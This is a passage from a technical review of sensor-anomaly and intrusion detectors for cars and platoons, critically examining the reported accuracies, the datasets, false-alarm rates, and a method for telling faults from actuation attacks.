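The follower reacts to its leader after a delay, which shifts the filter's residuals away from zero. A chi-square test on standardised position and speed residuals draws a circle around zero and raises an alarm outside it, so it suits shifted residuals badly. Wang and colleagues replaced the circle with a one-class support vector machine trained on residuals from anomaly-free driving. Training solves this problem:

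minimise ½‖ω‖² + (1/(pl)) Σ ξⱼ − ρ
subject to ω·Φ(eⱼ) ≥ ρ − ξⱼ and ξⱼ ≥ 0

There are l training residuals eⱼ. The function Φ transforms them so that a flat boundary, set by ω and ρ, becomes a curved one in the original plot. Each ξⱼ measures how far a residual falls outside the boundary, and the designer chooses p, the largest share of training residuals that may do so. In use, the machine scores a new residual e by its closeness to some of the training residuals:

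score(e) = Σ αᵢ exp(−‖e − eᵢ‖² / (2h²))

Training sets the weights αᵢ, and h sets how quickly the score falls with distance from the training residuals. An alarm sounds if the score is below ρ. Suppose training keeps two residuals, 0 and 1, with weights of 0.5, and that h is 0.5 and ρ is 0.3. A residual of 0.5 scores 0.61 and passes, while a residual of 2 scores 0.07 and fails. The accepted range, about −0.5 to 1.5, is centred on the training data rather than on zero.

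In the earlier case, where fault-free residuals average 0.5 metres per second, the 1% chi-square test would detect a sudden error of −1 metre per second 6% of the time. A boundary centred on 0.5 would detect it 28% of the time, with fewer false alarms.

Correcting for the average residual would achieve the same result in this example. But the shift caused by delay has one sign when the car speeds up and the opposite sign when it brakes, so no single correction can remove it. A fixed learned boundary has to be wide enough to cover both shifts.

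Wang and colleagues therefore trained four machines with different values of p and switched between them based on the average of recent residuals. The detector uses a tight boundary when the average is small, to catch slight errors, and a looser one when it is large, to avoid discarding readings that may be genuine. However, a lasting false offset also raises the average, so it could loosen the boundary just when the detector needs a tight one.

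### How much the learning added

The researchers trained the machines on 400 seconds of driving and tested them on another 200. They compared the full detector with two simpler versions. Both replaced the learned boundary with a chi-square test, and the second also assumed constant speed instead of using the leader's motion. The table gives the AUC of each detector.

| Anomaly size setting | Delay | Constant speed, chi-square | Car-following model, chi-square | Car-following model, learned boundary |
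|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.906 | 0.972 | 0.981 |
| 1 | 0.5 s | 0.902 | 0.970 | 0.979 |
| 1 | 1.5 s | 0.894 | 0.970 | 0.978 |
| 0.1 | None | 0.776 | 0.945 | 0.947 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 s | 0.764 | 0.940 | 0.945 |
| 0.1 | 1.5 s | 0.768 | 0.920 | 0.929 |
| 0.05 | None | 0.729 | 0.923 | 0.936 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 s | 0.726 | 0.912 | 0.926 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 s | 0.721 | 0.888 | 0.894 |

For the smallest anomalies with no delay, the car-following model raised the AUC by 0.193 and the learned boundary added another 0.013. Most of the improvement therefore came from a better physical model and information about the vehicle ahead. These anomalies are subtle, since the setting of 0.05 is a variance. A typical spike is 0.22 metres or metres per second, and about a third of spikes are smaller than 0.1.

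The learned boundary improved every result, but apparently not mainly by correcting the shift caused by delay, which was the reason for using it. That correction should matter more as the delay grows, but the average improvement over the three anomaly sizes was about 0.008 with no delay, 0.009 at half a second and 0.008 at 1.5 seconds. The machines may instead have helped by fitting the shape of the residuals' distribution better than a circle does, or by switching between boundaries.

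The test also favoured the physical model because, as in the 2020 study, the follower's simulated motion came from the same Intelligent Driver Model that the filter uses. On the road, the model would therefore probably add less than 0.193. The learned boundary could then add more than 0.013, because it would have more model error to learn. The researchers recommend collecting data from real cars with adaptive cruise control.

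An attacker could keep the residuals normal by falsifying both the leader's message and the follower's readings to fit the car-following model. Wang and colleagues consider this unlikely because the attacker would have to know the model and how the threshold changes. The learned boundary adds no protection against such an attack because it uses only the residuals.

### A network and a filter that both check the data

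Some of the same researchers had already combined a CNN with a Kalman filter and chi-square test in *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Identification in Automated Vehicles* (van Wyk, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Their design uses speed from the car's own sensor, speed from satellite positioning, and acceleration. The CNN processes these three signals together, so it can learn how they normally relate. They report that the combination detected anomalies and identified their sources better than either the CNN or the filter alone.

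Two detectors can work better than one if they miss different anomalies. Suppose each catches 28% of the errors of 1 metre per second and has a false positive rate of 1%, as in the speed example. If their mistakes are independent and either can raise the alarm, together they catch 48%, but the false positive rate rises to about 2%. A single chi-square test set to a 2% false positive rate would catch 37%, so the combination is still better. If both detectors make the same mistakes, the combination catches only 28%. Raising the alarm only when both detect an error would nearly eliminate false alarms, but independent detectors would then catch only 8% of the errors.

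A CNN and a filter that use the same speed reading are both affected by its noise, so their mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent. A comparison of the combination with each part alone should therefore use the same false positive rate for all three. Otherwise, some of the combination's extra detections may come only from raising more alarms.

A better network can also outperform the combination. Javed and colleagues reported higher F1 scores for their CNN and LSTM than for this hybrid, on the same recorded drives and with the same kinds of added anomaly. The gains were largest for spikes. For offsets, they were only 0.37% in data with a single type of anomaly and 1.15% in mixtures. These differences are small, but they show that the filter was not essential to good results on this data. However, Wang and colleagues report that replacing the hybrid's filter with their augmented filter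 from 2020, which estimates the effect of the delay, improves the hybrid's performance.

### CAV-AD: a filter that only names the sensor

The Kalman filter has a smaller role in a newer design, *CAV-AD* (Rahman, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2024), where a CNN detects the anomaly and the filter identifies the sensor it came from. An "amplification block" first enlarges suspicious readings. If a reading differs from the next by more than a set amount, or is identical to it, the block adds a multiple of the reading to itself. The CNN then scans each stretch of data with kernels of every length up to half the stretch, so the designer does not have to choose a length.

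This makes anomalies easier to detect, but it can enlarge genuine readings too. Hard braking produces sudden changes, and a sensor that rounds its readings can repeat the same value when the car holds a steady speed.

The test used the same three signals that van Wyk and colleagues used. CAV-AD's F1 scores were 83–89% for spikes and 91–96% for constant anomalies lasting ten seconds. For spikes, Rahman and colleagues report a 5–27% improvement over the earlier hybrid and Javed and colleagues' network.

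The spikes were very large, though, with a standard deviation of 100, which is 360 kilometres per hour for a speed in metres per second. No ordinary car can change speed by more than 2 metres per second in a tenth of a second, and a rule that rejected any such change would catch about 98% of the spikes. A plain Kalman filter was also enough to detect very large spikes in the scores that Jafari Naeimi and colleagues collected, although CAV-AD had the harder task of picking out one type of anomaly from a mixture.

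The step that identifies the faulty sensor has a more basic problem, because it relies on a clean recording of the same drive, which a car on the road does not have. The filter first runs through the recording without anomalies and stores its predictions. The program then compares the corrupted readings with these predictions and flags any sensor whose reading differs by more than 2. On the road, the filter would have to predict from readings that might already be false, so its estimates could drift toward the false values.

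Even with clean predictions, the threshold of 2 is too high to catch many lasting errors. The constant anomalies added a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 5 to the reading, so about 40% of them would fall below the threshold. Rahman and colleagues demonstrate the identification step only on spikes, using plots, and report no success rate.

Removing CAV-AD's amplification block lowered the scores, so the block seems to help in this test. The study does not compare the detector with and without its filter, and the CNN raises the alarm, so CAV-AD is weak evidence that a filter improves detection.

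### A learned vehicle model inside a filter

A filter needs to predict how the car will respond to a command, which depends on its mass, engine, tyres and other quantities that are hard to measure. *Data-Driven Intrusion Detection in Vehicles* (Bian, Farsi and colleagues, 2024) uses a small neural network for this prediction, with five inputs, 20 hidden units and one output. The network predicts the acceleration 50 milliseconds later from the pedal and steering commands and the car's current motion. An unscented Kalman filter then uses the predicted acceleration to calculate the next speed. This type of filter works well with a neural network because it doesn't need the model's derivatives.

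The network keeps learning while the car drives. To avoid learning from an attack, it learns more slowly when the residual r is large:

learning rate = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−c‖r‖))

The designer chooses the scale c. The learning rate is 0.5 when the residual is zero, 0.27 when c‖r‖ is 1 and 0.05 when it is 3. Lowering the rate as the residual grows protects the network against sudden attacks but hardly at all against slow ones. In the earlier example of a drifting speed sensor, the residual settled at 0.14 metres per second. With c set to 1, the learning rate would be 0.47, so the network would learn the false readings almost as fast as normal ones. The network would also learn slowly after a genuine change, such as a heavy load, when it most needs to adapt.

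Bian and colleagues tested the detector in CARLA, a driving simulator, with denial-of-service attacks that repeatedly blocked a command or a sensor reading. They chose the threshold that gave each method its best F1 score. These are the results for blocked commands:

| Measure | Linear Kalman filter | Unscented filter with network |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.478 | 0.883 |
| Attacks detected | 42.9% | 93.6% |
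| False positive rate | 36.4% | 18.5% |

The improvement is large, but the comparison changes several things at once. The linear filter used a fixed force of 340.5 newtons for air and rolling resistance and did not learn while driving. A comparison with an unscented filter that uses well-measured physical equations would be fairer and would show how much the network contributed. The linear filter's F1 score also fell as the threshold rose and was best at the lowest threshold tested, so a lower threshold might have improved it, though with even more false alarms.

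A false positive rate of 18.5% is also far too high for a car, because at ten readings a second it means nearly two false alarms every second. The F1 score doesn't reflect this because the test data contained about as many attack readings as normal ones.

The detector sums recent residuals and measures how much they vary, and it raises an alarm only if both results are high. This rule suits the type of attack in the test, which switches on and off and so keeps the residuals varying. A steady false signal might make them vary only when it begins or ends, so the alarm could stop while the attack continues. Bian and colleagues leave false data injection for later work.

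### GPS-IDS: a vehicle model that selects the data

*GPS-IDS* combines physics and learning more loosely. The researchers used a bicycle model, a navigation system and a controller to choose 14 quantities to monitor, including position, speed, yaw rate, steering angle, distance from the planned path, and the number and quality of satellite signals. A classifier then learns from labelled examples what these quantities look like in normal driving and during a false satellite signal.

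The classifier uses the quantities themselves, not the difference between a measurement and the bicycle model's prediction. The bicycle model therefore mainly helps in choosing the inputs, and it puts no physical limit on what the classifier learns. The bicycle model was also rough. The researchers set the tyre stiffness to 1 without measuring it, and their printed equations have the wrong sign for a stable car, so any sideways speed would more than double every second.

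The experiment was unusually realistic in that the researchers transmitted false satellite signals to a moving vehicle. The vehicle was a one-tenth-scale rover that normally travelled at about 1 metre per second in open areas in Tucson, Arizona. For safety, they limited the transmitter's range to less than 3 metres. They compared seven classifiers, and a simple neural network did best, with an average F1 score of 94.4% across three sets of recordings.

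One recording captured the start of an attack. The network raised an alarm after 10 seconds and the rover's extended Kalman filter after 23. Part of the delay came from the attack itself, which needs 4 to 7 seconds to block the genuine signal and take effect. Still, a car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 200 metres in 10 seconds. One attack is too little evidence to compare the two methods reliably. The filter's alarm was also a general failsafe that required large uncertainty in two sensors for a full second, so a filter designed to detect false positions might have responded sooner.

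In the attack the researchers graphed, the rover lost contact with all its satellites and its apparent speed reached 80 metres per second. A one-line rule could detect the attack from either sign. Testing the classifier with and without the satellite-quality inputs would show whether it relied on the rover's motion or mostly on the lost signal.

The choice of inputs also did not ensure that the classifiers worked in a new place. A support vector machine trained on the main campus recordings had an F1 score of 99.8% on data from a park about four miles away. When it was trained on the park data and tested on the campus data, its score fell to 10.9% because it detected only 6% of the attack readings. The neural network's scores varied less, at 99.0% in one test and 92.4% in the other.

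The average F1 score rose to 97.1% on simulated city driving, but the attacks in that test were crude. The false positions varied randomly, with as much spread as the car's positions over its whole trip, so the car would have appeared to jump around the town.

In *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles*, Tsai, Abrar and Hariri (2026) reuse the GPS-IDS vehicle model and much of its detection method to detect attacks on a different sensor, a depth camera. They shone a laser into the camera of a small self-driving test car to make it worse at detecting obstacles. The best classifier, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), had an F1 score of 84.5%. Its precision and recall imply that it missed about 11% of the attack readings and wrongly flagged about 22% of the normal ones.

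The cross-validated result of 84.5% is a better guide than a separate test by Tsai and colleagues, which missed no attacks and had a false positive rate of 3.98%. That test used a single sample in which 78% of the readings were attacks, compared with 49% in the full data set. The cross-validated score is lower than the one in GPS-IDS, which is unsurprising because a false position immediately changes where the car appears to be, while a blinded camera may have little effect on the car's motion until there is an obstacle to avoid.

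### When the combination has both parts' weaknesses

A detector that puts a learned boundary around a filter's residuals has a weakness from each method. The boundary can only use the information left in the residuals. If the filter's estimate has followed a false sensor reading, as in the speed example, the residual is small and any boundary around normal residuals would accept it. The boundary also depends on its training data, so new tyres or a different delay could cause false alarms and require retraining.

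Using a network inside the filter creates a different problem, because the chi-square test depends on the uncertainty of each prediction, which a simple network doesn't estimate. Suppose the errors in its speed predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second on dry roads but 0.6 in rain, which the training data didn't include. If the test still assumed 0.3 in the rain, the false positive rate would rise from 1% to about 7% with the sensor noise from the earlier example.

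Combining a network with a filter is more promising when each uses information that the other lacks. In a later thesis, Bian adds a second detector to the unscented filter because an attack can leave a car's motion physically plausible. For example, a false command to drive through a red light can produce ordinary speeds and accelerations. The second detector uses neural networks to judge whether the car's path makes sense given the road, traffic signals and nearby vehicles. Bian reports that the combination improves detection and reduces false alarms. The added protection depends on genuine information about the surroundings, since a false report of a green light would make the same path look reasonable.

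## How far can the reported accuracy be trusted?

Many of the detectors described so far score above 95%, and a few above 99%. In most cases, researchers added the errors to the data themselves, so the scores measure how well a detector finds the errors its designers had in mind. They are a weaker guide to how it would perform on the road, where anomalies are rare and may look quite different.

### What 203 studies tested

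Solaas, Tuptuk and Mariconti (2024), in *Systematic Review*, screened 2,160 articles on anomaly detection in road vehicles and kept 203, published between 2013 and 2023. Their criteria excluded supervised models, which learn from labelled anomalies. Of the 203 studies, 136 trained their detectors on data from real vehicles, 50 on simulations and 15 on both. However, a recording from a real car counted as real-world data even if the researchers added the anomalies afterwards. The anomalies came from these sources:

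| Source of the anomalies | Studies |
|---|---|
| Random changes to the data | 48 |
| Attacks that researchers carried out while recording | 41 |
| Simulated attacks | 28 |
| An algorithm that generates anomalies | 24 |
| Real anomalies, mostly potholes and other road damage | 11 |
| No clear explanation | 50 |

None of the datasets contained an attack from outside a laboratory or a controlled test. In about a quarter of the studies, readers cannot tell where the anomalies came from.

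The choice of metrics makes the scores harder to interpret. While 86 studies reported accuracy, only 33 reported the false positive rate, and 21 reported accuracy alone. Accuracy alone is not very informative when most of the data are normal, as with the steering and throttle monitor. Only 18 studies reported detection time, which ranged from 0.06 milliseconds to 6 seconds. These studies probably measured different things, such as the time to process one message and the time for evidence to build up.

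Only nine studies released their models, so other researchers can rarely check the results. While preparing *CAN We Trust Your Results?*, Koltai, Ács and Gazdag (2026) tried to reproduce SAIDuCANT, a widely cited CAN detector by Olufowobi and colleagues. They found that a table in the original paper appeared to swap the counts of correctly detected attacks and correctly passed normal messages, which inflated the scores. The original researchers confirmed the inconsistency.

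Later reviews cover more methods but do little to establish how accurate they are. *Anomaly Detection in Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Baccari, Hadded and colleagues, 2024) sorts detectors for sensor data into statistical methods, classical machine learning and deep learning, and assesses them qualitatively. The survey by Althunayyan and colleagues is more useful for interpreting scores because it treats known and unknown attacks separately. But reviews mostly have to rely on the scores that researchers report. Koltai and colleagues provide better evidence because they reran several detectors under the same conditions.

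### Why injected anomalies flatter a detector

Researchers who inject anomalies don't have to wait for a rare fault, know exactly when each anomaly starts and ends, and can test two detectors on identical errors. This makes injection a reasonable way to compare detectors. But the resulting detection rate depends on how large the researchers made the errors as well as on the detector, so it can mislead readers who take it as a property of the detector alone.

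In the earlier speed example, a chi-square test with a 1% false positive rate has these chances of catching a sudden error on the first reading:

| Injected error (m/s) | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 92% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% |

A researcher could honestly report any of these figures for the same detector. An attacker who knew about the detector would probably choose an error near the top of the table and maintain it.

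A second problem affects detectors that learn from labelled anomalies. If the same program creates the training and test anomalies, the detector can learn to recognise patterns specific to that program. Suppose a speed sensor rounds its readings to one decimal place, and the program adds errors such as 0.537 without rounding the result. A network could then find nearly every false reading by checking for extra decimal places, and it would score almost perfectly on the test. The network would miss a real fault inside the sensor, because the faulty readings would still be rounded.

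The way researchers divide their data can also inflate the reported accuracy. If they randomly assign individual readings from one drive to training and testing, most test readings will come a tenth of a second before or after a training reading. The network then only has to recognise a drive it was trained on. Testing on separate drives, or better still separate cars, avoids this.

One-class methods train only on normal driving, so they cannot learn patterns specific to an anomaly generator. Their reported accuracy can still be inflated if the injected errors are large or if the researchers chose the threshold using the test anomalies.

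### When almost every reading is normal

Solaas and colleagues argue that catching as many anomalies as possible should be the top priority, because missing one can be dangerous. But if anomalies are rare, false alarms quickly outnumber correct ones.

Suppose a car takes 10 readings a second and its detector has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It checks 36,000 readings an hour, so it raises 36 false alarms an hour. Now suppose that 100 hours of driving include one attack lasting 10 seconds, and the detector catches 99% of the false readings:

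real alarms = 0.99 × 100 = 99
false alarms = 0.001 × 3,599,900 ≈ 3,600
share of alarms that are real = 99 / (99 + 3,600) ≈ 2.7%

Catching every false reading instead of 99% of them would leave the share at 2.7%. Reducing the false positive rate makes a far bigger difference:

| False positive rate | False alarms per hour | Share of flagged readings that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 360 | 0.3% |
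| 0.1% | 36 | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 3.6 | 22% |
| 0.001% | 0.36 | 73% |

Even these figures are optimistic, since most cars will probably go far longer than 100 hours without an attack. With one 10-second attack in 10,000 hours, the share of alarms that are real falls to about 0.03% at a 0.1% false positive rate.

This is why a high F1 score in a test can be misleading. In a test where 10% of the readings are anomalous, the same detector would have a precision of 99.1% and an F1 score of 99%. In the 100 hours of driving, its precision would be 2.7% and its F1 score about 5%, because anomalies are much rarer there. The false positive rate doesn't depend on the share of anomalies in the test, so it is more useful than precision or F1 for predicting performance on the road.

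The calculation counts single readings. Waiting for several suspicious readings in a row would remove most false alarms if they were independent. In practice they cluster, because a hill or gust missing from the model can keep the residual high for seconds at a time. So the number of false incidents per hour could be far below 36, but researchers have to measure it on long recordings of ordinary driving rather than calculate it from the rate for single readings.

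### The same detectors on other CAN data

Koltai and colleagues tested five CAN bus detectors on seven public datasets. They trained the detectors only on normal traffic and mostly kept the default settings. Three of the detectors work directly on the messages. FlowNGram learns which identifiers usually follow one another, MBA-OCSVM draws a one-class boundary around message statistics, and AssocRules learns which vehicle states usually occur together.

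The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the true positive rate and the share of normal data that the detector correctly passes. A detector that guesses, or that always gives the same answer, scores 50%. CIDv2 is a single dataset with recordings from two cars and a test bench. The table leaves out the test bench recordings.

| Dataset | FlowNGram | MBA-OCSVM | AssocRules |
|---|---|---|---|
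| OTIDS (Kia Soul) | 50.0% | 89.0% | 50.0% |
| CIDv2 (Opel Astra) | 80.0% | 82.8% | 50.0% |
| CIDv2 (Renault Clio) | 71.0% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Car-Hacking (Hyundai Sonata) | 82.8% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
| CrySyS | 98.3% | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| DAGA (Volvo V40) | 99.8% | 56.6% | 67.6% |
| ROAD | 55.6% | 96.5% | 57.8% |

Each detector did well on the data from its original study but performed close to chance on at least one other dataset. FlowNGram was nearly perfect on DAGA and almost useless on ROAD, while the reverse was true of MBA-OCSVM. A study using only one of these datasets could therefore have found either detector to be better, depending on which dataset it used.

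The comparison between the two CIDv2 cars is the most informative because the attacks on them were identical. AssocRules had an F1 score of 30% on the Opel and 89% on the Renault, so the difference probably came from the cars' normal traffic.

Some of these failures don't show up in F1 scores. On DAGA, MBA-OCSVM had an F1 score of 97.8% but a balanced accuracy of 56.6%. Koltai and colleagues grouped messages into one-second windows and counted a window as an attack if it contained at least one malicious message. This left very few normal windows in DAGA. If 96% of the windows contained an attack, a program that flagged every window would also have an F1 score of about 98%.

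Two neural networks that read decoded signals also did worse on data from real cars. Hanselmann and colleagues' CANet had an F1 score of 87.8% on SynCAN, a synthetic dataset they also created, but 15.6% on ROAD and 30.8% on CrySyS. CANShield, an autoencoder with convolutional layers, scored 86.3%, 65.7% and 26.5% on the same three datasets. Koltai and colleagues suspect that SynCAN is too easy because its signals are few and similar. More tuning for each car might have raised the lower scores, although a search over the main settings made little difference. On the other hand, for detectors that output a score, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1, which a car could not do without labelled attacks.

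Scores also varied by type of attack. MBA-OCSVM had an F1 score of 94.2% for denial of service but 2.7% for replayed messages. For suspension attacks, in which a control unit's messages stop arriving, none of the three message-based detectors scored above 13.5%. This result suggests that tests of sensor detectors, which tend to leave out missing data, miss a serious weakness.

### Shortcuts in the data

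A detector can score highly on some datasets without learning to recognize attacks. In the Car-Hacking dataset, which Koltai and colleagues describe as apparently the most widely used, its creators recorded the attacks while the car was stationary and the normal traffic while it was moving. A network could score highly by learning to tell whether the car was moving. Several studies in the review by Solaas and colleagues report 100% precision and recall on parts of this dataset.

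*On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) trains decision trees, whose rules people can read, on common datasets. Many of the datasets contained only simple attacks that were easy to tell from normal traffic, and the trees tended to learn quirks of the data instead of anything meaningful about the vehicle. A high score can therefore come from a rule that a real attacker could easily avoid. The analysis is preliminary and covers only detectors that classify one message at a time, so it does not show whether networks with a memory have the same weakness.

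In *can-sleuth*, Kidmose, Kidmose and Meng (2025) ran sixteen learned detectors on six datasets. They found that the tests in one dataset, can-train-and-test-v1.5, can show when a detector has overfitted to one type of vehicle, but the three UNIMORE datasets, which include DAGA, cannot. FlowNGram's 99.8% on DAGA is therefore weak evidence that it would work in another car. The researchers also examined how dependence between training and test data affected results on the UNIMORE datasets.

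Moving a trained detector to a new car is harder still. In *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026), researchers set a threshold for a 1% false positive rate on one dataset and applied the detector unchanged to others, where the false positive rate rose to 100%. Transfer worked better between some individual cars. A detector moved between a Hyundai Sonata and a Kia Soul, which share 22 message identifiers, still caught 94–98% of attacks, but with a false positive rate of 25–47%. The false positive rate reached 100% for a Chevrolet Spark, which shares only two or three identifiers with the others.

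Recalibrating on the new data restored F1 scores of 0.66 to 0.88 on all but one dataset, where the score was 0.15. A manufacturer would normally calibrate a detector for each vehicle model, so the failure without recalibration is less of a concern. The score of 0.15 is more worrying because it came after recalibration.

### A simple threshold on an instrumented car

Complicated detectors do not always beat simple ones. The Southwest Research Institute in Texas compared three methods using satellite positioning, wheel-speed and LiDAR data from its own Lincoln MKZ. The first was an autoencoder that uses data over time. The second was DBSCAN, an algorithm that groups nearby data points and treats isolated ones as outliers. The third was a threshold based on time and magnitude, which presumably raises an alarm when an error is large enough for long enough. According to the institute's *Detection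 and Mitigation of Erroneous and Malicious Data in Vehicle Sensor Networks*, the threshold worked best, detecting most of the faults and coping with noise in the data.

The project summary gives no detection rates, false positive rates or number of trials, so the size of the advantage is unknown. The researchers simulated the faults by modifying sensor data. If they defined each fault by its size and duration, a threshold on those two quantities was well suited to detecting it. The autoencoder might have done better on faults that changed the relationship between sensors while every reading stayed plausible.

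Simple methods also did well in a comparison on the ROAD dataset. According to Koltai and colleagues, Blevins and colleagues tested four methods that check the timing of CAN messages and found that simple methods that assumed no particular distribution of the intervals could outperform those that did. They also found that even very precise detectors could produce many alerts. Neither result shows that simple rules are generally better, but both are good reasons to include one in every test of a neural network. Without that comparison, readers cannot tell whether the network detected difficult anomalies or easy ones.

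### How good is good enough?

The detection rate a vehicle needs depends on what happens when the detector misses a fault or attack. *Road-side Based Cybersecurity in Connected and Automated Vehicle Systems* (Masoud, Wang and colleagues, 2023), funded by the US Department of Transportation, studies this for platoons. The same analysis appears in *Anomaly Detection and String Stability Analysis in Connected Automated Vehicular Platoons*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues.

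They use the idea of string stability. A platoon is string stable if a disturbance, such as the first car briefly slowing down, shrinks as it passes from car to car. Suppose the first car slows by 1 metre per second. If each car passes on 90% of the disturbance it receives, the platoon is string stable, and the tenth car slows by only about 0.4 metres per second. If each car passes on 110%, the platoon is not string stable. The tenth car then slows by about 2.4 metres per second, so light braking at the front becomes hard braking at the back.

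False readings can make a stable platoon unstable. In the study's model, every car has a detector that catches an attack with probability p and then replaces the false data with correct data from the roadside. If even one of the N cars misses the attack, the model treats the whole platoon as compromised. The chance that all of them catch it is

q = pᴺ

The researchers then average the platoon's normal and compromised behaviour:

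average response = q × (normal response) + (1 − q) × (response under attack)

Each response is a matrix describing how a disturbance passes from one group of cars to the next. The platoon counts as "pseudo string stable" if every eigenvalue of the average matrix has magnitude below 1 at every frequency, so that a disturbance eventually dies out along a very long line of cars.

In the main example, ten cars each receive data from up to three cars ahead. The attack makes a car's own speed appear 5 metres per second too low and the gap 15 metres too long, and it shifts the relative speed by 6 metres per second so that the car ahead seems to be pulling away. All three errors encourage the follower to speed up. The platoon remains stable on average only if q is at least 0.86. Each car therefore needs a detection rate of

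p = 0.86^(1/10) ≈ 0.985, or 98.5%

By the same formula, a platoon of 20 cars would need about 99.2%. Jafari Naeimi and colleagues reported a recall of 98.35% for false positions, which would fall just short of the ten-car requirement, though their test involved different errors.

The 98.5% requirement holds only if the cars miss attacks independently. If they use the same detector and receive the same false data, they may well miss the same attacks. In the extreme case where they always succeed or fail together, each car needs only 86%. The requirement may also be stricter than necessary because one missed attack counts as a failure of the whole platoon.

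Other assumptions make the requirement too lenient. The model assumes that roadside data is correct and available whenever a detector raises an alarm, so a false alarm does no harm because it only replaces one good reading with another. A detector that flagged every reading would have a detection rate of 100% and meet the requirement. On a real road, the replacement data may be late, missing or false, so the requirement needs to limit false alarms too.

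Average stability doesn't guarantee safety either. A platoon can be stable on average while disturbances temporarily grow among some of its cars, and the researchers note that long delays can eventually cause a crash that the stability analysis does not capture. Delay can destabilise the platoon even without false values. In the study's example, the platoon stayed stable as long as the delay in each car's own sensors was below about 2 seconds, while delays in radio messages mattered much less.

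The study also tested detectors on a simulated ten-car platoon behind a leader with a recorded speed. With an average delay of 1.5 seconds, a chi-square test on an ordinary extended Kalman filter had an AUC of 0.866. Estimating the effect of the delay raised it to 0.938, and using a one-class support vector machine with the ordinary filter raised it to 0.964. The support vector machine's learned boundary thus added about 0.10, compared with roughly 0.01 in the 2019 car-following tests, so its value depends heavily on the set-up. The study does not report how many false alarms its detectors would raise at a 98.5% detection rate, and this cannot be read from an AUC, so it is unclear whether any of them would meet the study's own requirement at an acceptable false positive rate.

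### Ranking the evidence

Showing that a detector meets such a requirement takes many trials. The detector on the Toyota Camry caught all nine staged attacks on its position data, but a detector with a true detection rate of only 72% would catch all nine about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 98.5%, researchers would need the detector to catch about 200 independent attacks without a miss.

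False alarms are easier to measure because the test requires no attacks. If a detector runs for 300 hours of varied, ordinary driving without a false alarm, its false-alarm rate is probably below one per 100 hours. Solaas and colleagues found that none of the models they reviewed had been tested in the real world, so the models lacked even this simple measurement.

The table ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest by how much of each test is real. A large test on recorded data can still give a better estimate of detection rates than a few road trials. SwRI's project belongs with the recorded-data tests because the researchers altered the sensor readings and did not interfere with the sensors.

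| Evidence | What is real | What it can support | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | At most some recorded inputs, such as the leader's speed | Whether a method can work if its model is right | Masoud and colleagues' platoon; most tests of observers and fuzzy models |
| Recorded data with injected anomalies | Normal driving and sensor noise | Comparisons between detectors on the same errors; false positive rates for similar driving | SwRI's Lincoln; Jafari Naeimi and colleagues' position detector |
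| Test vehicle under attack | The vehicle's hardware and its response to the attack | Whether the method catches that attack on that vehicle, and how quickly | The GPS-IDS rover; the ROAD recordings from a car on rollers |
| Public road | Traffic, weather and ordinary use | False alarms per hour and, with enough real or staged anomalies, detection rates | The nine staged attacks on the Camry; no study described here used real attacks |

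## Can a vehicle's motion alone show whether an anomaly is a fault or an attack?

Worn tyres might make a car's wheel-speed sensor read 2% too high. An attacker could produce the same numbers by multiplying every reading by 1.02, and any detector score computed from them would also be the same. *Attack-Resilient Design for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2023) describes residual-based detectors as widely used for both faults and attacks. They work for both because they respond to an anomaly's effect, whatever its cause.

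But some faults and attacks affect the vehicle differently. An attacker who falsifies commands can push the car only in ways that its actuators allow, while a burst tyre may push it in another way. In *On Distinguishability of Anomalies as Physical Faults or Actuation Cyberattacks*, Roy and Dey (2023) base a test on this difference.

### Comparing the direction of a push

Roy and Dey start from a linear model with an unknown input η:

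ẋ = Ax + Bu + η

The matrix A describes how the state x changes without a command, and B describes the effect of the command u. If an attacker adds a false command α, then η = Bα. If a component fails, then η = Ef, where f is the size of the fault and E specifies how the fault affects each state variable. Engineers can work out E from a failure mode and effects analysis, which lists the ways each component can fail and the consequences.

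A sliding mode observer estimates η from the correction it needs to follow the measurements. The metric then compares the estimate with every input an attack could produce and every input a fault could produce:

M(η) = ‖η − B(BᵀB)⁻¹Bᵀη‖ − ‖η − E(EᵀE)⁻¹Eᵀη‖

The first term is the distance from η to the nearest possible attack, and the second is the distance from η to the nearest possible fault. The result is positive when η is closer to a fault and negative when it is closer to an attack.

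In Roy and Dey's example, the state consists of two quantities, with B = (3, 2) and E = (2, 5). A false command of size 1 pushes the first quantity by 3 units per second and the second by 2. The effects of attacks of different sizes all lie on the line through the origin along B, and the effects of faults lie on the line along E.

| Estimated input | Distance to attack line | Distance to fault line | Metric | Verdict |
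|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | 3.05 | 0 | +3.05 | Fault |
| (3, 2) | 0 | 2.04 | −2.04 | Attack |
| (1, 1) | 0.28 | 0.56 | −0.28 | Attack, but weakly |

For the input (1, 1), the nearest attack is (1.15, 0.77) and the nearest fault is (0.48, 1.21). The attack is slightly closer. If the second component of the estimate were 1.3 instead of 1, the metric would be +0.08 and the verdict would change to a fault.

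How often this happens depends on the noise. If the error in each component of the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2, the verdict for (1, 1) reverses about 23% of the time, while the verdict for (3, 2) almost never does. But an attack a tenth as large, (0.3, 0.2), would look like a fault nearly a third of the time. An attacker can therefore make the cause harder to identify by keeping the attack small, which also makes the attack harder to detect.

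Roy and Dey simulated one fault and one attack. The fault grew slowly along (2, 5), and the attack replaced the controller's command with one that drove both quantities to 1. The metric classified both correctly once the observer had settled. During the first 0.2 seconds of the fault, the metric was zero or negative, so a system that acted immediately could have treated the fault as an attack.

These results are weak evidence for the method's accuracy. Both inputs lay exactly on the lines the metric uses, and the study describes no sensor noise or model error in the simulations. The runs mainly show that the observer can recover an unknown input. The model also doesn't represent a vehicle.

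### What the verdict depends on

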